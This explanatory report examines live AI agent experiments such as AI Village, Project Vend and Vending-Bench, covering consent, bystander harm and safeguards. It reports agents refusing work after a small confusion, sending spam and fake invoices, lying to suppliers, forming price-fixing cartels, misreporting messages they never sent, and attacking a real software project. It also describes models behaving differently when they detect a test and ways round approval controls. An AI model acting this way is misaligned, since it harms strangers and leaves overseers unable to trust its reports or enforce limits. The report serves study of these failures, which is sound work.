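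The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, but the researchers then decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

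| | AI Village emails | Zurich comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI | In the signature and a notice | Only after the experiment |
| Deception | None apparent in the email to Pike | Invented people and experiences |
| Aim | To see how agents pursue an open-ended goal | To measure whether AI can change people's minds |
| Recipients | Strangers whom the agents picked | Forum users who had invited counterarguments |
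| Human review of each message | No | Yes |

The Zurich experiment was more harmful than the Village, even though its researchers reviewed every message, as Willison would later ask the Village to do. Pike could see at once that a model had written to him and delete the email, but the Reddit users had no such choice because the researchers had designed the study to keep them from knowing that a model was writing to them.

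### Why is consent so hard to get?

Researchers normally choose participants before a study starts, so they know whom to ask for consent. The Village's organisers could not have asked Pike on Monday, because the agent only chose him on Thursday, minutes before emailing him. Having the agent ask for consent first would not have solved the problem either, because that request would also have been an unsolicited email.

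In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst explains that researchers can go without advance consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. The researchers must also tell people as soon as possible what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. If the study takes place in a community, such as a school or a forum, they need permission from whoever is in charge of it.

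The Christmas emails pass the first test, because most people get unwanted email every day. The second is harder to judge. The organisers could have given the agents a list of volunteers willing to receive acts of kindness. This would have shown whether agents can do something kind, but not whether they realise that a stranger might not want to hear from them, which was the more important finding.

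The emails did worst on telling people afterwards. The notice warned recipients that conversations would be public, but it did not explain the study or offer to remove anything. When Willison quoted the Village's public logs, he had to redact Pike's address, so the organisers had apparently been publishing it. The address was not Sage's to publish, even though anyone who knew the GitHub trick could already have found it.

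It is also unclear whether an ethics committee would have considered Pike a participant. US federal rules on human-subjects research cover people about whom a researcher obtains information, for example by interacting with them. The Village's organisers were studying the agents, so Pike seems to have been someone they contacted through the experiment but did not study. However, they had also defined success as the recipients' appreciation, which could make the recipients part of the data. The rules mainly bind research that the federal government conducts or funds, so they may not have applied to Sage in either case.

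The Zurich experiment affected people outside the study. The researchers measured whether the person who wrote a post changed their mind, but everyone else who opened the discussion could also read the invented stories. Hurst's rule about communities offers these people some protection because moderators can object on behalf of all their users, but people contacted by email have no moderator to object for them. The Zurich committee has since said that it intends to coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

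One alternative is to let people contact the agents first. On 26 December a follower of the Village suggested a website where people could ask for help, and the agents built a working form within hours. Everyone who used it would have chosen to take part, but most would probably have been people who already liked the project, so the organisers would have learned little about how agents treat everyone else.

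### What happened to the bystanders?

| Effect | Documented | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Two programmers wrote to the Village to complain; Stockholm police returned a permit sketch; suppliers received "EMERGENCY" emails | How much time people lost in total |
| False information | Claude agents made false claims to charities and journalists; Mona posed as café employees in emails to regulators; Zurich's accounts invented life stories | Whether any charity, journalist or official acted on a false claim |
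| Moderation work | Websites removed agents' posts and accounts; Reddit improved its detection tools | How many hours this took |
| Upset | Pike, Abramov and van Rossum objected to the emails; Reddit users and moderators objected to the Zurich study | How recipients who never replied felt; lasting loss of trust in the forum |

The evidence on moderation is patchy. Tekofsky reports that Reddit banned OpenAI's o1 during the Village's first fundraiser. During the second, moderators of the blogging platform Hashnode deleted a post drafted by gemini-3-1-pro, according to the agent's *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders*. The agent concluded that the moderators seemed "actively hostile to automated content", though a moderator might describe the deletion as enforcing the rules. The Zurich accounts also made work for Reddit. According to a spokesperson quoted in Research Live's *Researchers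 used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, and had since refined its automated tools. Software may have done much of this work, so we can't infer from the number of bans how much time moderators spent.

The hardest effect to estimate is how many people were upset. There were three known objections to at least 157 acts of kindness, or about 2%, but this counts only people who wrote back or posted about it. Some of the others may have been pleased, some may have been as annoyed as van Rossum and deleted the email, and some may never have seen it because it went to spam.

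## Why did the organisers use the real world instead of a simulation?

The organisers used the real world mainly because simulations leave out what real people do, such as the behaviour of customers in Anthropic's shop, who caused many of its losses. But simulations can also reveal problems, and they do so without affecting real people. In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, agents had already broken down over small misunderstandings, and in its successor they have lied to suppliers. Real-world experiments are most useful for finding problems that nobody had thought of, while simulations are much better for finding out how common those problems are.

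### The organisers' case

Their case rests on four claims:

- **Simulations miss things.** Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that they "only get you so far", and that the shop had exposed the company to a "sheer variety of unexpected situations". Tekofsky argues that standard benchmarks test narrow abilities in controlled settings, while the Village brings out behaviour such as what agents do when they get stuck.
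- **The behaviour matters for future products.** Tekofsky expects reliable agents to automate much of the work people do on computers. Anthropic argues that how useful a model is to the economy depends on whether it can work for days or weeks without help.
- **Today's agents are too weak to do much harm.** The organisers mostly imply this. Tekofsky calls current agents "fairly unreliable and slow", and Anthropic warned that mishaps like Claudius's would have higher stakes once more businesses ran on agents. It makes sense to find the faults while they cost a few hundred dollars.
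- **The public learns more from events than from scores.** Tekofsky wants to show progress in a form that a broad audience can understand, and compares the Village to a project in which Claude plays Pokémon.

The claim about future products is the hardest to dispute, since companies already sell agents. But not every failure will recur in those products. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks misclicking buttons, and a product connected directly to the online shop wouldn't need to click them. Failures in dealing with people are more likely to persist, because better tools don't help an agent judge whether a customer is lying.

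### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) described the simulation in February 2025, shortly before the office shop opened. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, and pays $2 a day to operate it. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them orders, and instructs a second agent to do the physical work, such as stocking the machine and collecting the cash. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

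Another model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about the real companies. The customers are just a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is a measure of how strongly sales react to the price. Each day the simulation then calculates roughly:

sales = normal sales × price effect × day and season × weather × variety of stock

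Suppose a drink in the simulation normally sells ten cans a day at $2, and each 1% increase in price cuts sales by 2%. If the agent charges $2.20, which is 10% more, it will sell about eight cans a day, with some random variation.

The agent's score is its final net worth, counting cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person play for five hours.

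| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The breakdowns usually started with a delivery. An agent had the delivery date for its goods and assumed they had arrived by that morning, though they might come later in the day. A second agent then reported that it had nothing to stock. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the models often concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

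In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it emailed the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It had lost only $24 by then and still had $476, but it refused to do any more work on the grounds that the business was now a matter for the police. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had kept its money, and gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped using the correct format for its tools and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.

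### What the simulation did and didn't predict

Claudius's breakdown that spring also grew out of a mistake about restocking. Vending-Bench had already shown that a shopkeeping agent might escalate a small confusion into a crisis, although nobody could have predicted details like the blue blazer.

The simulation used a formula in place of customers, so it couldn't show how an agent would handle people who asked for a tungsten cube or complained that a colleague got a better discount. Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average in the simulation, while the newer Sonnet 3.7 lost a fifth of its money in the office. The two tests differed in other ways, but customers who could talk are an obvious reason for the gap.

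The simulation also let Backlund and Petersson test whether agents fail because their context windows fill up, which is how organisers later explained failures in the newsroom and the Stockholm café. They compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling, found a correlation of only 0.17 and concluded that memory limits were not to blame. That correlation is fragile, since it rises to 0.81 without one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. The timing is better evidence, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

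Andon Labs has since used lessons from its real machines to build a new version of its simulation. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may now try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year and is scored only on the final bank balance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much as the best model.

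Models also behave dishonestly in the new version. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. This is much clearer evidence of dishonesty than the Village's emails to charities, and no person was deceived because the supplier was software. In a version with competing agents, the older Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games.

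Anthropic is right that simulations miss things, but they mostly miss situations nobody has thought to simulate. Once a real customer has demanded an unreasonable refund, a programmer can add a customer who does the same to the simulation and test every future model on it.

### Do agents know when they are being tested?

Another argument for using the real world is that a model may behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

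According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the Vending-Bench simulation as a test and remembered from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and a customer's complaint was an exam question. It also ordered in small quantities, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Its suspicion was partly justified, because Andon Labs has said publicly that suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt. But its score may be a poor guide to how it would run a shop it believed was real.

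The problem is common in other tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of the test shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

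A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time in a situation that tempted it to. When peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days, reports the comparison for only one environment and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a model that recognises a test could look far more honest in it than it will be at work.

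A real shop avoids this problem only if the agent believes that the shop is real. Tekofsky reports that by late 2025, agents in the Village more often assumed they were in training or an evaluation. On New Year's Eve, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its chain of thought that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation". The Village can still show how real people respond to an agent, since that doesn't depend on what the agent believes. But the organisers can't be sure that the agent is behaving as it would in ordinary use.

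An agent that mistakes real people for simulated ones can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

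Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model wrote in its reasoning that nothing was real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model may be behaving well only for the test.

### Are today's agents too weak to do much harm?

In spring 2025 this was a reasonable assumption. Claudius lost about $200, and that autumn most of the Village's outreach emails went to addresses that didn't exist. But the assumption gets weaker with every new model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is based on how long they take a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every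 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, when Claudius was running its first shop. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

Agents can still fall short as employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

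But an agent doesn't have to be good at its job to cause trouble. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails, about nine times as many as the Village's Claude agents had attempted in their two autumn campaigns. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from Hacker News and emailed them aggressively. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

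Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. It had reason to expect problems, because its earlier post, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, had reported that an agent lied and sent spam in a 24-hour trial. The company then repeated the experiment with seven models for three times as long.

An agent can become a nuisance long before it can run a business, because sending a fake invoice requires only an email address and a payment account, not a product that somebody wants. An agent's failure to make money is therefore poor evidence that it is harmless. By late 2026, organisers could no longer rely on the agents' incompetence to protect strangers.

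### What can a single run prove?

Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs, meaning that they show what agents can do but not how often to expect it. This is a sensible way to describe them, and it implies that an uneventful run tells us very little. Suppose a behaviour has probability *p* of appearing in each run. The chance that it never appears in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can ask how common it could be and still have a 5% chance of staying hidden:

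(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If no agent claims to be human in a single run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs where one would is 95%. If it doesn't happen in five runs, the bound is 45%, and after 20 runs it is still 14%. A month in which one agent never claims to be human is therefore almost no evidence that the next agent won't.

The Village has only one copy of each model, so an accident in an agent's first week can influence its results for months. When four agents believe in the same imaginary contact list, that is closer to one observation than to four. The goals and helpers also change, which makes it harder to compare one month with another. Tekofsky compares the project to anthropological fieldwork and points out that nobody can repeat the first fundraiser run by AI agents, because the world has changed since.

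Repeating a test can change the impression it gives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average in Vending-Bench, but it sold nothing in its worst run. If Backlund and Petersson had run the test only once, they could have concluded that the model was excellent at running a shop or hopeless at it.

Live experiments can include repeats too. In the contest that Andon Labs published in December 2026, each model started five businesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's lost between $18 and $254, and Claude Fable 5.2's lost between $95 and $503. If Andon Labs had given each model only one business, Claude would have lost less in four of the 25 possible pairings of these results. With five businesses each, GPT-6.2 Astra's smaller losses are less likely to be luck.

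But they don't make GPT-6.2 Astra the better entrepreneur. Claude made 11 of the contest's 12 sales. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs said GPT-6.2 Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending simulation, warns that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so researchers have to read the transcripts or change one thing at a time to find out.

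AISI's investigation of Mythos 5 used both a real incident and simulations. The incident showed that the model could attack a stranger's software, and simulated replications then found that it did so frequently and that models from other developers behaved similarly.

Anthropic could study Claudius's identity crisis in the same way, without real customers. It could start 40 copies of the model with Claudius's notes from 30 March, then truthfully tell 20 of them that they were using Slack and falsely tell the other 20 that they were using email. If 12 of the misled copies claimed to be human and only two of the others did, the false instruction would be a likely cause. If the numbers were similar in both groups, Anthropic could rule out a large effect from the instruction and try changing the notes instead.

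### Is publicity the main product?

Critics have accused Andon Labs of opening its San Francisco shop as a marketing stunt, and one could say something similar about most of these projects. An AI shopkeeper gets far more attention than a table of scores, and that attention is valuable to a company that sells or tests AI.

Reaching the public is an explicit goal of the Village. Its organisers run one continuous Village instead of many repeated trials partly because people can follow it more easily. This publicity makes it important that people come away with accurate beliefs. Events are easier to remember than scores but also easier to exaggerate, and people have often been misinformed, as when reports falsely said that Luna had fired someone.

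Simulations can also produce memorable incidents. One of the best-known stories about AI shopkeepers, Claude's email to the FBI, comes from a simulation. An organiser who mainly wants to show the public how agents behave could publish transcripts from simulations without involving any strangers.

Still, the live experiments produced more than publicity. Andon Labs used what it learned from its machines to make Vending-Bench harder, and Anthropic found a checklist that improved the shop's prices. Both companies also learned a lot about how people manipulate agents, mostly from Anthropic's employees and the Wall Street Journal's reporters, who knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed trying to fool it. The organisers have a good case for using real people, but a much weaker one for using people who never agreed to take part.

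## How was the exposure limited, and did the limits hold?

The limits on money mostly held, but organisers often restricted contact with strangers only after their agents had caused trouble. Nof1 could not lose more than the $60,000 it put into Alpha Arena. The AI Village's agents could at first write to almost anyone, and the organisers added rules one at a time over the following year. Even the strictest of these rules works only if the agents follow it.

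### Five kinds of safeguard

The most dependable safeguard is to leave out a tool or cap what it can do. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius's email tool could not send real email, so Claudius could not email a supplier, regardless of its own reasoning or anyone's attempts to persuade it. In DX Terminal Pro, a tournament in which people funded agents to trade joke cryptocurrencies, the agents could swap coins but could not withdraw money or change their owners' settings. Software outside the model also rejected any trade above a maximum size.

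Barton and colleagues report an internal test in which newer models raised the share of correctly constructed transactions from 87% to 96%, and software checks outside the model raised it to 99.9%. But these checks only catch invalid trades, so a valid but foolish trade can still go through. In one test before the launch, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours after a coin crashed, because they had not understood that its holders would get compensation.

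Organisers can also restrict who comes into contact with the agents. Project Vend served mostly Anthropic's staff, and in Project Deal the agents bargained only with each other, on behalf of employees who had signed up. The Agent Village gave personal agents to people at a gathering in California in June 2026. According to Cosmos Institute, these agents also negotiated with each other before their owners heard about a possible connection. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) reports that the agents of 239 residents found 9,688 possible connections but suggested only 572 meetings. If each suggestion went to two people, the average resident received about five in four weeks.

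Instructions are the easiest safeguard to add, and they can cover situations that no existing software handles. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents talked with people. The researchers added a paragraph to the agents' prompt banning manipulation, deception and threats, with examples such as attributing a false opinion to a celebrity. Examples probably help, since an agent may not classify an emotional appeal as manipulation.

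However, a model can follow an instruction and still do the opposite of what its author wanted. In tests for DX Terminal Pro, the company set minimum percentages for how often agents should watch the market without trading. The agents treated these rough percentages as hard rules, and those on the highest activity setting traded less than those on the middle one. The company fixed this by removing the percentages.

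A person can also approve an action before it happens, as people at Andon Labs did with the dismissal at Andon Market. This helps only if the person is paying attention and has accurate information. In the Agent Village, both people had to accept an introduction, and they did so in 147 of 572 cases. But Huxiu also reports that agents made up some of the information in their profiles, so a resident could have agreed to meet somebody because of a hobby an agent had invented.

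Finally, organisers can watch what agents do and correct their mistakes afterwards, if those mistakes can be undone. Bottleneck Labs voided the fake invoices its agent had sent but could not take back the agent's 2,797 spam emails.

| Experiment | Safeguard | Kind | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | No payment interface; in phase one, no real email | Tool left out | From the start |
| Project Vend | Customers mostly Anthropic staff | Restricted contact | From the start |
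| Project Vend | Required checks on prices and delivery times | Instruction | After the losses of phase one |
| AI Village | Public logs; organisers could step in | Watching and correcting | From the start |
| AI Village | Group chat closed to viewers | Restricted contact | Summer 2025, when agents needed less help |
| AI Village | Ban on unsolicited email, later on other outreach | Instruction | After complaints in December 2025 |
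| AI Village | Approval for outreach | Human approval | April 2026, after agents had misjudged what people would value |
| Alpha Arena | $10,000 per model, trading tools only | Tool capped | From the start |
| DX Terminal Pro | No withdrawals by agents; maximum trade size | Tool left out or capped | From the start |
| DX Terminal Pro | Ban on invented trading rules | Instruction | After problems in tests before the launch |
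| Project Deal | Only employees who had signed up | Restricted contact | From the start |
| OpenLife | People monitored the agents and could stop them | Watching and correcting | Throughout |
| Andon Market and Andon Café | Fixed starting budgets | Tool capped | From the start |
| Andon Market | People review dismissals | Human approval | Before the dismissal of August 2026 |
| Agent Village | Both people must accept an introduction | Human approval | From the start |
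| Bottleneck Labs' business trial | Staff voided fake invoices | Watching and correcting | After the incident |

### How the AI Village's rules changed

When the Village opened in April 2025, anyone watching could write to the agents. AI Digest records that in June a user promoting an esoteric productivity framework nearly "jailbroke" them, or talked them out of their normal limits. The organisers closed the chat that summer, mainly because newer agents could work without help.

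Closing the chat limited viewers' influence on the agents, but it didn't restrict how the agents could affect other people. In October, when Reddit blocked the agents' campaign for their benefits website, they switched to emailing charities.

On 26 December 2025, after the complaints about the Christmas emails, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents stopped, and started preparing contributions to other people's software projects instead. According to AI Digest, the organisers sent a second message 37 minutes later that also ruled out comments and proposed code changes on GitHub. The agents still had the goal of doing as many kind acts as possible, and the first message had ruled out only unsolicited email, so they weren't defying the organisers.

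In March 2026 the organisers asked the agents to contact AI agents outside the Village. Within half an hour the agents had reported opening more than 20 "issues", or public discussion threads, on other projects' GitHub pages, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026). Some of these issues did not exist, so the agents had to check which messages they had really sent. An organiser who relied on the agents' reports would not have known which messages were real either.

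In April the agents advertised their fundraiser on the Effective Altruism Forum, where an appeal by Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew a reply warning that such comments might be spam. By the middle of the month the organisers had widened the ban to all unsolicited outreach to humans. The new rule, which gemini-3-1-pro quoted in a post, also banned posting on websites that "haven't expressed their interest". The agent cancelled a planned campaign on IndieHackers, a forum for entrepreneurs.

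On 14 April the organisers gave the agents a tool for requesting approval, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*. An agent enters the recipient and content of its message, and an organiser approves or denies it. To be approved, according to Binksmith, the message "should provide substantial value to the human recipient". The organisers had noticed that agents often overestimated how much people would value their messages, or did not think about it at all.

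This is a demanding standard. A thank-you note to a famous programmer would probably fail it, since it may be pleasant but is hardly of substantial value. An appeal for donations would be hard to justify under it too, because most of the benefit goes to the charity rather than the person who receives the appeal.

Tekofsky accepts that the organisers could have foreseen all the problems of 2025, but argues that it is hard to predict how severe a problem will be or what form it will take. That uncertainty is a good reason to start with strict rules. If the organisers had required approval for all outreach from the first day, then relaxed the rule where it proved unnecessary, they would not have had to guess which channel the agents would try next.

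### Gaps in the approval rule

Agents do not need approval to answer people who wrote to them first, or to contact AIs outside the Village. Both exemptions make sense but leave gaps. For example, someone who writes only to say "Stop", as Guido van Rossum did, has also contacted the agent, so the agent can send a long, unwanted apology without approval.

Outside AIs usually have people working with them. A message meant for an agent on a project's GitHub page will often notify the human maintainers as well. Hermes, one of the agents the Village met in March, had a human companion called Carla. Within days of that contact, the two helped the Village's agents submit a comment to NIST, the US standards agency, after technical errors had blocked the agents' own attempts.

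There is little evidence on how well the approval tool works. A bug stopped every request from getting through on the first day, and the organisers fixed it on the second. *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a later post by gemini-3-1-pro, reports that the agents had asked to promote the fundraiser on several platforms and were still waiting for answers. Meanwhile, they posted only on platforms where they already had permission. This suggests that agents follow the rule even when it hinders their goal, though the evidence comes from a single campaign.

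Waiting for approval slows the agents' projects, but it also helps make approval effective, because each message now takes some of the organiser's time as well as the recipient's.

Binksmith does not give the number of requests or the share the organisers approve. Those figures would not show whether the approved messages were valuable to recipients, because the organisers make that judgement themselves, and they had misjudged it with the Christmas emails. They could check their judgement by asking a sample of recipients whether the message had been worth reading.

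### Why not just take away the agents' email?

When Willison wrote about the Christmas emails, he at first thought that telling agents not to send email was a poor solution, since the organisers could disable their accounts. He then realised that an agent could use its computer's browser to open a free email account elsewhere. Even after removing a tool, the organisers still have to tell the agents not to replace it.

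The approval tool has the same weakness. When an organiser denies a request, the scaffold prompts the agent not to send the message but does not block it from doing so.

The organisers could build a firmer barrier by letting the agents visit only approved websites, but then the Village couldn't show what agents do on the open internet, which is its purpose. A less restrictive option would be to hold any email from the agents' official accounts to a new recipient until a person approves it. This would not stop an agent determined to get around the rule, but it would catch one that had forgotten it, as agents that keep condensing their own notes may do.

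Claudius was much easier to restrict, because running a shop takes only a few tools. But an agent with few tools can still be manipulated. Anthropic reports that employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price, and the main obstacles were Claudius's judgement and the person who would have had to pay for the gold.

### Does disclosure help?

With an AI notice like the one in the email to Rob Pike, people learn that an AI wrote to them only after the message has arrived. Even a carefully written notice can leave it unclear who is responsible.

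In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes a September 2026 email that was better than most. It came from "Christopher", an agent on a commercial platform called iLands, and offered to write a short memo about a publishing tool. The agent disclosed that it was an AI, made a specific criticism of the product and added that "no is a complete answer". Kgomo still could not tell whether a person had used software to contact him or the software had acted on its own, or who would take responsibility if he replied. Even when an agent is polite, the recipient still has to do the work of declining.

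The Village's public transcripts provide a different kind of disclosure, and Willison used them to trace the email that Pike received. An outsider could not have done this with Project Vend, because the public sees only the messages that Anthropic or a journalist chooses to quote.

People who write to the agents, or receive messages from them, risk having their names, addresses and messages appear in a public log. Researchers can also get copies of the transcripts, and the organisers can't delete a message from a copy somebody has already downloaded. The agents' emails include a notice about this, but the notice doesn't amount to permission, and by the time recipients read it, their address is already in the record.

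The organisers could replace outsiders' names and addresses with labels before publishing. This would have little effect on research on the agents, which is mainly about what the agents wrote, but it would make public scrutiny harder. Willison found the exchange by searching for Pike's name, and would have needed another way to find it if the name had been removed. A reasonable compromise would be to remove email addresses in every case, and names whenever someone asks.

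### Who paid for the mistakes?

Nof1 lost about $17,700 of its own money in Alpha Arena. The companies behind Project Vend bore its losses, although some employees also waited for orders that never came. Andon Labs, a start-up, pays for its shop and café, so its investors bear part of the loss. The Village depends on donations, so its donors get less for their money when the agents spend a week on something that doesn't exist. In DX Terminal Pro, the agents' owners lost their own money, after the company had told them that they might.

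All these people had chosen to take a financial risk. An Anthropic employee who was tired of Claudius could ignore its shop. The staff in San Francisco and Stockholm are in a weaker position, because an agent's mistakes can disrupt their working hours and days off.

The experiments affected bystanders who had not agreed to take part, and limiting an agent's budget does not limit what bystanders can lose. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents had $2,100 to spend between them, but if each of their spam emails took someone a minute to deal with, the recipients lost about 47 hours in total.

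This difference helps explain why limits on money were in place early and limits on outreach were not. A company sees its losses in its own accounts and has an obvious reason to stop them, but it learns that its agents are wasting other people's time only if someone complains, and most people just delete the email.

### Which limits depend on weak or cooperative agents?

Some of strangers' protection in 2025 came from the agents' weaknesses, such as making up email addresses, and it disappears as models improve. Some software projects still rely on such weaknesses. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* passes on a recommendation that projects make contributors sign a licence agreement through a browser login. This works as a "human detector" because agents are "bad at that today". Projects that use this check will eventually need to replace it.

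Other limits depend on the agents' cooperation, including the ban on unsolicited email, the approval tool and any correction an organiser sends in the chat. The Village's agents have mostly, but not always, cooperated. During the game with hidden saboteurs, according to Asterisk, the agents voted out a colleague that had suffered a technical failure. An organiser explained the failure the next day. The agents acknowledged the explanation but let their vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the colleague had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Nothing important was at stake in the game, but in another setting an agent that treats its organiser as just another participant could decide that a rule about outreach does not apply to it.

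Few limits hold regardless of the agent's abilities and goals. GitHub imposed one in June 2026 when it suspended the accounts of the Village's whole organisation, which stopped the agents from publishing any code there. AI Digest reports that they prepared 17 bundles of changes and waited. Withholding a payment tool can work just as well, provided that the agent has no other way to pay and that the person who pays for it checks what it is buying. That person probably didn't check in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where the agent got its PlayStation.

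### Which rules apply to such experiments?

Universities already have procedures for studies in which people talk to AI. The ethics commission of ETH Zurich, for example, approved the design of *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a study of urban planning, including its use of language models. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a service for finding study participants, and told them repeatedly that they would be interacting with AI. They asked participants not to enter personal details and stored demographic data separately from people's answers.

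Most of this assumes that the researchers know who will take part, so it is poorly suited to the Christmas emails, though it would have suited the Village's psychology survey.

Some standards work covers agents themselves. *Safe and Ethical Open-Source Agent Architectures* (Di Maio, 2026) proposes safeguards against harassment and mob behaviour by groups of agents, and its topics include limits on how fast agents can act. It is a March 2026 discussion draft for community groups of the W3C, which develops web standards. Such drafts invite comments and are not binding.

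General laws cover parts of the problem. The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 requires commercial emails to include the sender's postal address and a way to opt out, which would have been useful to Pike. The law would probably apply to emails advertising the agents' merchandise, but not to thank-you notes.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless this is obvious. The Act set this duty to begin in August 2026, a few months after Mona had posed as an employee in emails to regulators in Stockholm. The Act exempts research and testing before a system's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, so describing a café as an experiment may not be enough to exempt it.

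None of these rules settles whether an agent should write to a particular stranger. The Village's criterion of substantial value addresses that question, but it is one charity's policy and does not apply elsewhere. Five months after the Village introduced its approval tool, Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that agents on iLands were doing useless tasks and then begging people for money.
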